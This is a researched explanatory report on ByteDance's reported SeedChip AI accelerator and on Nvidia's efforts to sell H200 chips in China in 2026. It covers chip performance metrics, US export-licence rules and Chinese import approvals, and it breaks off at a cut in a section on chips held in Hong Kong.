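# ByteDance's SeedChip plan and Nvidia's China business in 2026

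## What Reuters reported in February 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

ByteDance, the Chinese internet company best known as the parent of the video app TikTok, also develops AI models and runs the chatbot Doubao. Nvidia, an American company, dominates the supply of processors for training and running such models. On 11 February 2026, the news agency Reuters reported that ByteDance was developing its own AI chip, codenamed SeedChip, and planned to produce at least 100,000 chips that year. Nvidia was then trying to rebuild its Chinese sales with the H200, an older but still powerful chip. The US government had agreed to license the H200 for China, but the Chinese government had not clearly agreed to let it in. Commentators saw ByteDance's plan as a further obstacle to Nvidia's sales there.

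Chip supply had been a problem for Chinese companies since October 2022, when the US banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Washington then restricted the software and machinery for making such chips (CSIS, *Where the Chips Fall*), so Chinese factories could not easily fill the gap. Buyers could not count on the weaker chips that the rules still allowed, either. In April 2025, the US halted without warning exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China under earlier limits (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Acceleration or Autonomy?*).

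### The claims and the people behind them

The Reuters story *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026) drew on four unnamed people, but no single claim came from more than two of them.

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| ByteDance is developing an AI chip and is in talks with Samsung Electronics to manufacture it | Two |
| ByteDance aims to receive sample chips by the end of March 2026 | The same two |
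| ByteDance plans to produce at least 100,000 chips for inference in 2026 | Two: one of the first pair and a third person |
| Production could rise in stages to as many as 350,000 | One |
| The Samsung talks include access to scarce memory chips | One |
| ByteDance plans to spend over 160 billion yuan on AI-related procurement in 2026 | One |

The 350,000 figure is the upper end of a gradual increase and has no date, so it is not a forecast for 2026. The fourth person spoke only about a January staff meeting, where Zhao Qi, the executive in charge of Doubao, acknowledged that ByteDance's models lagged behind those of OpenAI and other leaders and promised continued support for AI development.

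The budget was 160 billion yuan, which Reuters converted to about $22 billion. Its source said that more than half would go toward buying Nvidia chips, including H200s, and advancing the in-house chip. That is more than 80 billion yuan, or about $11 billion, for both purposes combined. Reuters did not give separate figures, so the story doesn't show how much ByteDance meant to spend on SeedChip or on Nvidia chips. By the source's account, ByteDance still intended to buy from Nvidia while it worked on its own chip.

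A ByteDance spokesperson said the information about the company's in-house chip project was inaccurate but did not say what was wrong. The error could be in the quantity, the manufacturer or the stage the project had reached. The spokesperson also did not directly address the procurement budget. Samsung declined to comment. Wider coverage added no independent confirmation. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, summarised the claims with Reuters as its only source.

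Not much of this is established. People who apparently knew about the matter told Reuters that ByteDance had a chip project and was in talks with Samsung, and ByteDance disputed the account without correcting it. Reuters also reported that the company had been seriously hiring chip staff since at least 2022, which makes the existence of some project easier to believe than any particular number. The 100,000 chips were a production target for a product that ByteDance had not yet launched or received samples of.

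### Training, inference and the case for a custom chip

Training uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the trained model to answer users' requests, as ByteDance's servers do when somebody asks Doubao a question. Training a large model uses a large number of chips at once, often for weeks, whereas inference is a stream of small jobs that continues for as long as people use the product.

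Both kinds of work run on AI accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, uses the term for high-performance chips used for tasks ranging from language processing to autonomous systems. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which were developed from chips for drawing computer graphics and can run a very wide range of programs.

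A company that designs a chip for itself can give up much of that range, as Google did with its tensor processing unit, or TPU. In *TPUs vs GPUs for Transformers (BERT)*, Dettmers (2018) describes the TPU as an engine for multiplying matrices that does little else. The restriction is less limiting than it might seem, because matrix multiplication made up about 90% of the computation in BERT, the Google language model he analysed. The narrower design also saves energy. Lecture notes from Louisiana State University (LSU) attribute the saving to large grids of simple arithmetic units, called systolic arrays, which need fewer energy-intensive reads from the chip's local storage for each calculation.

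This approach suits inference better than training, partly because inference is more predictable. Researchers who train new models keep changing their methods and want hardware that can run whatever they try next. A company serving a finished model knows which operations the chip must repeat billions of times.

Volume matters too, because designing a chip costs roughly the same however many the company makes. Each $100 million of design cost adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip if ByteDance makes 100,000 of them, and about $290 if it makes 350,000. Only a company that runs a great deal of inference can use enough chips to justify the design cost.

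In return, the company gets a lower cost per answer. Nvidia describes the task of an inference accelerator as delivering the most output to a very large number of users at the lowest total cost of ownership. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a reference page from a chip research firm, puts the cost of an H200 at about $1.22 an hour for the largest cloud companies. Suppose that such a chip produces 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) every second. It would produce 3.6 million tokens an hour, at about 34 cents per million. A custom chip that ran at the same speed for 80 cents an hour would reduce the cost to about 22 cents per million. The speed and the 80 cents are invented, but a buyer has to make the same comparison, and a slow custom chip can easily cost more per token even if it costs less per hour.

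A specialised chip may, however, become less useful if model designs change, whereas a GPU would need only new software. Specialised chips can also be used for training, as Google did when it trained BERT on TPUs. The distinction between training and inference still matters for Nvidia's position in China, because an inference chip displaces Nvidia's chips only where ByteDance would otherwise have used them for inference. McGuire, who opposes selling H200s to China, thinks Chinese companies would probably use them mainly for training.

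### From a design to a finished accelerator

ByteDance would design SeedChip but would need a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's accelerators, is the largest foundry, and Samsung runs a competing foundry business. In a step called tape-out, the designer sends the finished design to the foundry for a first production run, which produces sample chips. Engineers test these samples for faults. A serious fault means revising the design and paying for another run, so a company with samples may still be far from volume production.

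Reuters gave no tape-out date for SeedChip and did not say who was making the samples. An advanced chip usually takes months to manufacture, so samples by the end of March would suggest that a foundry already had the design in February or was about to get it. Yet Reuters described the talks with Samsung as still under way. Both could be true if the talks were about volume production, but this is a guess.

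Beside the processor, an accelerator also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that hold the model's parameters and feed them to the processor quickly. The H200 differs from its predecessor, the H100, mainly in its HBM. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), both use the same processor, but the H100 has five stacks of HBM and the H200 has six of a more advanced type.

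A shortage of HBM can hold up production even when processors are plentiful. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) in 2025 but would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of HBM. Supply was also tight outside China in 2026. The Institute for Progress argued that the H200 and all the leading US accelerators were competing for at least one of three inputs: advanced processor wafers, HBM and the packaging that joins the two.

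This is why the Samsung talks were attractive for memory as well as manufacturing. Samsung makes memory chips and runs a foundry, so a single negotiation could cover both. However, Reuters referred only to "memory chip supplies" and did not specify HBM.

### Measuring a chip: processing performance and memory bandwidth

US export rules measure an accelerator's power by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the export-control office of the US Commerce Department:

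TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations on their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet rating, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold in the 2023 rule, with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

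SemiAnalysis gives the H200's 8-bit rating as 1,979 trillion operations per second. For the H20 the figure is 296 trillion, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). So:

- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H200 therefore has about 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the H20 a 16-bit rating of 148 trillion, which leads to the same TPP, since 148 × 16 is also 2,368. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives a slightly different TPP for the H200, 15,840, which is the figure you get if you round the rating up to 1,980 first.

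Nvidia deliberately kept the H20's TPP low. Under the 2023 rule, the TPP threshold for controlling a data-centre chip depended on its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. The threshold was 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more, and 2,400 for those with a density of at least 1.6 but below 3.2. TweakTown gives the H20's density as 2.9, so its threshold was 2,400, and its TPP was 32 points below that.

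The H200's rated speed is about 6.7 times the H20's when both are measured the same way, though some accounts put the gap at 13 times. The larger ratio appears in TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), which lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H200 and 296 trillion for the H20. Nvidia's H200 datasheet (2023) marks the 3,958 figure "With sparsity". Sparsity is a technique for models in which two of every four values are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Lockwood explains in *peak FLOPS* that Nvidia doubles the rating for sparsity although the chip does not perform twice as much arithmetic. The H20's 296 is an ordinary, or dense, rating. Halving 3,958 gives a dense rating of 1,979 for the H200, which is 6.7 times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires dense values for calculating TPP.

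The two chips differ far less in memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor, than in processing power.

| | H200 | H20 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit rating (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 6.7 times |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 6.7 times |
| Memory capacity | 141 GB | 96 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 1.2 times |

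For inference, the last row often matters most. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each (70 GB in all), this takes the H200 about 14.6 milliseconds and the H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic for one token, at two operations per parameter, takes the H200 0.07 milliseconds and the H20 0.47. Both processors spend nearly all their time waiting for data, so the H200's much faster processing barely speeds up output for a single user.

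The H200's lead returns as the number of users grows. A chip serving many requests together can read the parameters once for all of them, but it must do the arithmetic separately for each. On the same figures, and ignoring the memory each conversation takes up, processing becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous requests for the H20 and about 206 for the H200. Training is similar to serving many requests at once, so the Institute for Progress treats processing as the usual limit in training and bandwidth as the usual limit in inference. When the H20 was about to enter mass production, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* rated it over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. That advantage came from the H20's memory, since the H100 has the same processing rating as the H200.

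US officials now use both measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made chips eligible for case-by-case licensing for China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is below both limits.

Reuters did not report SeedChip's processing performance or memory bandwidth, so its 100,000 units cannot be converted into a number of H200s. The answer would also depend on which measure was used. If SeedChip matched the H20, 100,000 of them would equal about 15,000 H200s in processing performance but about 83,000 in memory bandwidth.

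## How commentators read the report

Other outlets began interpreting the Reuters story within hours. Most of the writers were technology and markets reporters working from the Reuters account, and none estimated how much revenue Nvidia might lose. Some thought the plan was bad for Nvidia, while others focused more on the memory chips, Samsung's foundry, or ByteDance's intention to keep buying from Nvidia.

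### A new obstacle for Nvidia

Yuvraj Malik of Stocktwits, a social network and news site for retail investors, argued most directly that the plan could hurt Nvidia. In *Nvidia’s Loss Is Samsung’s Gain*, an article Asianet Newsable also carried on 11 February, Malik (2026) called the plan "a new headache for Nvidia" if it succeeded. He wrote that Nvidia's Chinese sales had already collapsed as Washington and Beijing both used chip sales as leverage in trade negotiations. Nvidia was still waiting for approval to resume H200 sales, which he called a "key overhang", an unresolved problem that weighs on a share price. If China's large technology companies developed their own advanced chips, Nvidia could find it harder to rebuild its business there.

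Malik was describing two different problems for Nvidia. The H200 approvals determine whether it can sell in China at all, and its customers' in-house chips affect how much they would buy if it could.

The investment news feed Rallies added, in *ByteDance Eyes 100,000 Samsung-Made AI Chips, Secures Scarce Memory Supply*, that the plan could slow Nvidia's growth in China if more Chinese companies copied ByteDance. But ByteDance was not the first. Sen (2026) noted on 11 February, in *China's ByteDance In Talks With Samsung To Manufacture AI Chips*, that Alibaba had unveiled its Zhenwu 810E chip in January and Baidu had published a five-year plan for its Kunlun chips in November 2025.

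### Memory and Samsung's foundry

The AI news site The Decoder wrote in *ByteDance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production* that access to scarce memory chips made the arrangement particularly valuable to ByteDance. On 17 February, Adnan Farooqui of SamMobile, a site that covers Samsung, argued that Samsung could offer memory to customers who also gave its foundry some business (Farooqui, 2026). He cited speculation in South Korea that ByteDance was interested in the foundry only to secure memory.

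Samsung has reportedly bargained this way with AMD, Nvidia's rival in GPUs. According to The Daily Upside's *Pitted Against Dominant TSMC, Samsung Flexes Memory Muscle to Win Foundry Business*, Samsung agreed to supply AMD with more HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and the two companies agreed to explore whether Samsung's foundry could make AMD's next chips. The deal makes Farooqui's theory plausible, but it is not evidence of ByteDance's motives. If he was right, ByteDance planned the 100,000 chips partly to get memory, and the plan is weaker evidence that it wants to replace Nvidia.

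In October 2026, Asif Iqbal Shaik reported in *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung* (2026) that ByteDance was still interested in Samsung's memory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were all asking for ten-year contracts to supply memory for their AI servers. Those servers need memory whoever makes their accelerators, so we can't infer much about SeedChip from the request.

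Another SamMobile writer, Abid Iqbal Shaik, saw an opportunity for Samsung's foundry. Shaik's *Samsung may make AI chips for the firm behind TikTok* (2026), published on 12 February, listed ByteDance among the large companies attracted by Samsung's latest manufacturing process. Two weeks before the Reuters story, TrendForce's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly Expects 30%+ 2nm Order Growth in 2026* (2026) reported that Samsung had spoken of talks with major US and Chinese customers.

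Samsung's foundry recovered in early 2026, but analysts and industry sources attributed the recovery to products other than ByteDance's chip. Li and Tsai's *Samsung Foundry rebounds with utilization above 80% in 1Q26* credits Samsung's own Exynos 2600 phone processor and base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of HBM4 stacks. Park Yu-ak of Kiwoom Securities, quoted by DIGITIMES, named the same two products when he forecast a small operating profit for the second quarter.

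A sharp fall in Nvidia's sales could also hurt Samsung, because Nvidia is one of its largest memory customers. Nam (2026), in *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung*, reported in November that the brokerage KB Securities expected Nvidia to take 35% of Samsung's HBM shipments in 2027. But the analysts in that article thought Samsung would benefit from a more varied market, with Google, Amazon and AMD among its other buyers.

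### A hedge by a continuing Nvidia customer

Several writers noted that ByteDance was planning to buy Nvidia chips and make its own in the same year. Techstrong IT called H200 orders a "short-term fix" and SeedChip a long-term attempt at independence. City AM's *Tiktok parent Bytedance joins race to build in-house AI chips* placed ByteDance among companies trying to reduce their reliance on Nvidia, but also reported that ByteDance had set aside money for Nvidia's products.

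Henrik Bork began his article for an industrial trade site, *Bytedance Allegedly Plans to Produce Self-Developed AI Chips at Samsung*, by warning that Nvidia risked losing a major customer, but he ended it under the heading "Supplement Instead of Replacement". He expected ByteDance to keep using Nvidia chips for development. For inference, he thought it might increasingly turn to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, and later to its own. If so, SeedChip would compete with those Chinese suppliers at least as much as with Nvidia.

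Wendy Chang, a senior analyst at MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, made the strongest statement of China's continuing need for Nvidia, though she was not discussing SeedChip. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* covers Beijing's decision in January to let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 H200s. Chang called the purchases "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions because "the top AI players still need Nvidia chips to keep pace".

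Beijing was telling technology companies to buy from Huawei and Cambricon at the time. Its decision to let three of the largest buyers order from Nvidia suggests that officials also doubted whether domestic chips were sufficient. However, MERICS noted that additional security reviews had reportedly delayed exports, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200-class chips to China.

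Chang was describing what Chinese companies needed at the start of 2026, and Malik was describing what might happen if their own chips became good enough. The two views are compatible, because ByteDance could need H200s now and fewer Nvidia chips later.

### From talks to a pact

Reuters wrote that ByteDance was "in talks" with Samsung, and some outlets were similarly tentative. TechNode's *ByteDance said to be developing AI chip* (2026) referred to a "potential partnership". In South Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *China's ByteDance Developing In‑House AI Chip* included both the talks and ByteDance's objection to the story.

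Others made the arrangement sound more settled. Malik wrote "in talks" in his article, but the summary above it had ByteDance "partnering" with Samsung. The summary also dropped his "if" from the statement that Nvidia "would face a greater challenge" as Chinese companies scaled up their chips. Techstrong IT called the talks "advanced negotiations", and the headline of OODA Loop's *ByteDance reportedly working with Samsung on AI chip amid US curbs* described work already under way. Rallies' *ByteDance Secures Samsung Pact for 100k–350k AI Chips Challenging Alibaba* went furthest from Reuters, though its first sentence still had the companies in talks. Nemo's *Semiconductor Stocks (ByteDance AI Chip) Basket* offered investors a group of shares on the basis that ByteDance was "reportedly partnering" with Samsung.

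Other details changed too:

- **Quantity.** Malik made the undated figure of 350,000 chips an eventual annual rate, and Rallies put it in 2026.
- **Memory.** City AM and Techstrong IT specified high-bandwidth memory, which Reuters had not, and the newsletter asiabits wrote that ByteDance was already securing it.
- **Design.** Rallies described SeedChip as a 5-nanometre design. Sen gives that detail for a chip that ByteDance was developing in 2024 with Broadcom, a US chip designer, and Reuters did not say that the two were the same.
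- **Budget.** Bork, whose article is a machine translation, had about half of the 160 billion yuan going to ByteDance's own chip, leaving out the Nvidia purchases that shared the money.
- **Denial.** The Decoder wrote that ByteDance denied the project, when it had disputed only the information about it.

The budget error matters most for Nvidia, because it turns money that ByteDance might have spent on Nvidia chips into money for replacing them.

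Commentators' language grew stronger over the summer, after reports about a different ByteDance chip. On 29 June, *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance was working with the US company Qualcomm on a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs a server's ordinary software. A CPU works alongside accelerators rather than replacing them. Yet eight days later, the headline *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented ByteDance's chip work as a complete break with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs* meanwhile called SeedChip "incoming", although ByteDance had not launched it.

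### How the shares moved

Nvidia's share price barely reacted. Reuters published the story after US trading had closed on 10 February, with Nvidia at $188.54. According to Stock Alarm, the shares opened at $192.45 the next morning and closed at $190.05, up 0.8% on the day. They fell 1.6% on 12 February. Neither move was unusual, since the median daily change over the previous 15 trading days, up or down, was about 1.5%. Malik described sentiment among Stocktwits users as bearish, but it had already been bearish for two days, so the story cannot have been the original cause.

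In Seoul, Samsung Electronics rose 1.21% on 11 February and its memory rival SK hynix fell 1.83%, while the main index gained 1.00%, according to Financial News' *KOSPI closes up 1% at 5,350 level* (2026). Lee (2026), in *Samsung shares reverse drop as executive touts HBM4 advantage*, reported that Samsung's shares had been falling that day until a senior executive spoke confidently about its HBM4 memory, so the gain may not reflect how investors read the SeedChip report.

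The calm does not prove that SeedChip was harmless to Nvidia, because investors may have doubted the story or already expected little revenue from China. Later that month, Nvidia's shares fell 5.5% in a day after its quarterly results. Capelouto's *Nvidia stock falls despite strong earnings* attributed investors' caution mainly to doubts about whether AI spending could last. It also mentioned uncertainty over China, but only about whether Beijing would accept the H200.

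### What has to be true for SeedChip to hurt Nvidia

The "bad for Nvidia" reading depends on four premises:

1. ByteDance gets its chip made in volume and on time.
2. The chip does work that Nvidia chips would otherwise do.
3. Nvidia would have had permission to sell those chips.
4. Other Chinese companies do the same.

The premise that ByteDance can produce SeedChips in volume is the easiest to check. A signed foundry contract, samples that pass their tests and a committed supply of memory would all support it, and SeedChips running in ByteDance's data centres would confirm it. A redesign or a shortage of memory would count against it. A delay would push any sales Nvidia loses beyond 2026, but would not by itself end the threat to Nvidia.

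Even if SeedChip arrives on time, it may not replace Nvidia's chips. The best evidence that it had would be ByteDance cancelling an Nvidia order or moving Doubao's inference from Nvidia chips to SeedChips. SeedChip would not replace Nvidia's chips if it replaced Huawei's instead, or if ByteDance wants its H200s for training. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* describes inference as the more realistic opening for Chinese chips and training as the harder test. It also cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance trained Doubao on Nvidia GPUs in South-East Asian data centres.

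Nvidia needs a US export licence and Chinese import approval to sell H200s to ByteDance. If either government refuses, ByteDance's use of SeedChips takes no sales from Nvidia while the refusal lasts. Deliveries of H200s to ByteDance would support the premise that Nvidia has sales to lose.

This premise is in tension with the one about volume, because ByteDance has more reason to push ahead with its own chips when Nvidia's are harder to buy. SeedChip could therefore be most useful to ByteDance when it costs Nvidia the least revenue. Malik's argument partly avoids the problem because he was writing about Nvidia rebuilding its sales. A company that adapts its software to its own chips during a ban may buy fewer Nvidia chips when the ban ends. ByteDance's orders after sales reopened would be evidence of this, but they could take years to appear.

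ByteDance is only one customer, so its plan would be part of a large effect on Nvidia only if other companies made similar choices. Chinese chip companies had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited by eWeek. Evidence that Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent was replacing Nvidia's chips with its own would support the idea that they are making similar choices. Continued orders for Nvidia chips whenever the US and Chinese governments allowed them would weaken it. If those companies switched to Huawei instead, Nvidia would still lose sales, but not because of in-house chips.

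The argument requires volume, displacement and permission all to hold, so it is less likely to be right than any one of these premises. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all three would be about 34%, before considering whether other companies follow. The 70% figure is invented, and the premises are not really independent because volume and permission conflict.

### If the chip complements Nvidia's

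The rival reading is that ByteDance needs more computing power than any one supplier can provide, and will use its own chip in addition to those it buys from Nvidia. Baidu already takes this approach. Sen reports that the company runs its ERNIE models on its own processors alongside Nvidia hardware. The undivided budget that Reuters reported is consistent with this reading, but also with ByteDance gradually replacing Nvidia's chips with its own.

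The two readings lead to different predictions. If SeedChip complements Nvidia's chips, ByteDance should keep ordering from Nvidia after its own chip works, probably using Nvidia's chips for training and SeedChip for routine inference. ByteDance should also look for Nvidia chips elsewhere, such as in overseas data centres, if it cannot get H200s in China. If SeedChip replaces Nvidia's chips, Nvidia orders should shrink as SeedChips arrive, even when Nvidia has permission to sell.

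A rise in ByteDance's purchases from Nvidia would not be enough to show which reading is right. Suppose ByteDance bought 150,000 Nvidia chips one year and 200,000 the next, but would have bought 250,000 that second year without SeedChip. Its purchases would have grown by a third, but Nvidia would still have sold 50,000 fewer chips because of SeedChip.

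## How an H200 gets permission to reach a Chinese data centre

SeedChip can take H200 sales from Nvidia only where Nvidia is free to make them. In 2026 that depended on two governments, and each had more than one decision to make. An H200 on its way to a ByteDance data centre in mainland China had to go through roughly these steps:

1. TSMC manufactures the chip in Taiwan.
2. The US Commerce Department licenses Nvidia to export it to ByteDance, and Nvidia accepts the conditions.
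3. The chip enters the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff and an independent laboratory tests samples from the shipment.
4. Nvidia exports the chip from the United States.
5. The Chinese government approves the purchase and lets the chip into the mainland.
6. ByteDance takes delivery and installs it.

Early in the year, ByteDance's chips were held up because Nvidia had not accepted the US licence conditions. Later, the main obstacle was the Chinese government's refusal to approve large imports.

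### Why a chip from Taiwan goes through the United States

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented this in a January 2026 rule that relaxed its licence policy only for chips exported from the United States. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that exports from other countries, re-exports and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse a licence unless they have a reason to grant it. A chip flown straight from TSMC to Shanghai would face that presumption, so Nvidia has to bring it to the United States first.

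The US government charges a 25% tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States before going on to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff increase used the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government taxes the chips as imports.

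The 25% payment is a tariff on the chip's value at import, although some accounts call it a cut of each sale. With invented prices of $20,000 declared at import and $25,000 at sale, Nvidia would owe a tariff of $5,000 on an H200, while a 25% cut of the sale would be $6,250.

The tariff is also due before anyone knows whether the Chinese government will admit the chip, so the US government can collect it on an H200 that never reaches the mainland.

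### What the January rule requires

The January rule moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under which officials can still refuse a licence. To qualify for this review, a chip must fall below the limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, and it must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The second condition stops Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

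The company applying for the licence must certify, with evidence, that it meets conditions on supply, volume, customers and testing. An application that includes neither the certification nor a commitment to provide it before export goes back to the presumption of denial.

Nvidia has to show that exports to China would not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also show that the exports would not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. These conditions partly address the Institute for Progress' concern that H200s compete with newer accelerators for wafers, memory and packaging. But the second condition covers only foundry capacity, so a shortage of memory or packaging would count against an application only if it delayed a US order.

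**Volume.** The total processing performance that Nvidia exports to China in the form of a given chip can be no more than half of what it has shipped to US customers in the same chip:

TPP exported to China ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped for use in the United States

The US total runs from the chip's first commercial shipments to the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the limit is one chip for China for every two shipped to US customers. Nvidia would need to have shipped 800,000 H200s to US customers before it could send 400,000 to China. The limit will stop growing once US customers move to newer generations and stop buying the H200.

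**Customers.** Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and that no barred organisation will have remote access to them. It must obtain a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, which check who is using the buyer's services, and must describe the security of the buyer's site. It must also list the intended remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China or a few other countries, including Russia and Iran.

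These requirements are especially demanding for buyers that rent out computing power, as large Chinese internet companies do through their cloud businesses. Nvidia must verify that such a buyer will not transfer the weights (learned parameters) of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this could prevent the buyer from publishing those weights for anyone to download, as Chinese AI developers commonly do.

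**Testing.** Before each shipment leaves the United States, an American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must confirm the chips' specifications. It can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. Testing can reveal a chip that is more powerful than the licence allows, but not how the buyer will use it. If BIS withdraws a laboratory's qualification, exporters using it lose access to case-by-case review until they find another.

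### What "awaiting approval" meant on 11 February

By the time Reuters reported on SeedChip, US officials had already said they would approve a licence for H200 sales to ByteDance. On 4 February, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) relayed an earlier Reuters report, based on one person familiar with the matter, that the officials had said this about two weeks before. According to the report, Nvidia had not accepted the customer-check requirement as drafted, among other conditions. The requirement was meant to keep the chips away from China's military.

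The report did not give Nvidia's objections, but one may be that the rule makes Nvidia vouch for what happens in data centres that other companies own, and for users it may never deal with. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns exporters of "Compliance Burdens and Certification Risk" in the full title of its guide to the rule, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Beijing had meanwhile reportedly allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to order about 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS. That did not settle whether Chinese officials would let the chips into the mainland when they arrived. On the day of the SeedChip story, the decisions stood as follows:

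| Decision | Who had to make it | Position on 11 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider H200 exports case by case | US government | In force since 15 January |
| License sales to ByteDance | US government | Willing, on conditions |
| Accept those conditions | Nvidia | Not yet |
| Allow ByteDance to place orders | Chinese government | Reportedly yes |
| Admit the chips to the mainland in volume | Chinese government | Unclear |

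Commentators who described Nvidia as waiting for approval were therefore treating several decisions as one, including one that Nvidia had to make itself. SeedChip had no obvious effect on the dispute over US licence terms. It could have affected the Chinese decisions, because the government can refuse foreign chips more easily when Chinese companies have alternatives. But as far as Reuters reported, ByteDance did not yet have a sample of SeedChip, so the project offered officials little immediate help.

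### US licences and Chinese limits

In May, Reuters reported that the US had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The Financial Times later reported that the licences covered up to 100,000 chips per company. Nvidia had begun shipping small numbers of licensed chips by July, so it must have reached terms with Washington on at least some of these sales.

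At a congressional hearing on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, said that very few licensed H200s or equivalent chips had shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong. He called the quantity "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026), published a day after the hearing, found that the group of licensed buyers was growing while deliveries remained negligible.

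China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), had to approve every purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. More US licences could not remove that requirement.

*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, summarises a July report by the technology publication The Information. According to that report, Chinese officials had told companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that they could receive permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals could come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to give priority to Chinese processors for inference.

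ByteDance reportedly designed SeedChip for inference, and Beijing was already steering companies away from using the H200 for that work. If officials enforced this preference, SeedChips in mainland data centres would mostly replace other Chinese chips, and Nvidia would lose few H200 sales to SeedChip.

The policy is less of a barrier than an outright ban, though, because a company that received H200s for training could later use the same chips for inference. The reports do not describe how officials would check for this.

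The Financial Times reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) repeated the report and said several other companies were due to receive similar amounts. Server makers such as Lenovo were again offering H200 machines to Chinese customers.

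This was real progress for Nvidia, but each delivery was only a tenth of the 100,000 chips that the US had reportedly been willing to license to a single company. In January, Beijing had reportedly allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to order even more: 400,000 chips in total, or an average of about 133,000 each. Under the US limit, the three companies could have imported at most 300,000 of them.

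### The chips in Hong Kong

According to the Financial Times report, Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong.

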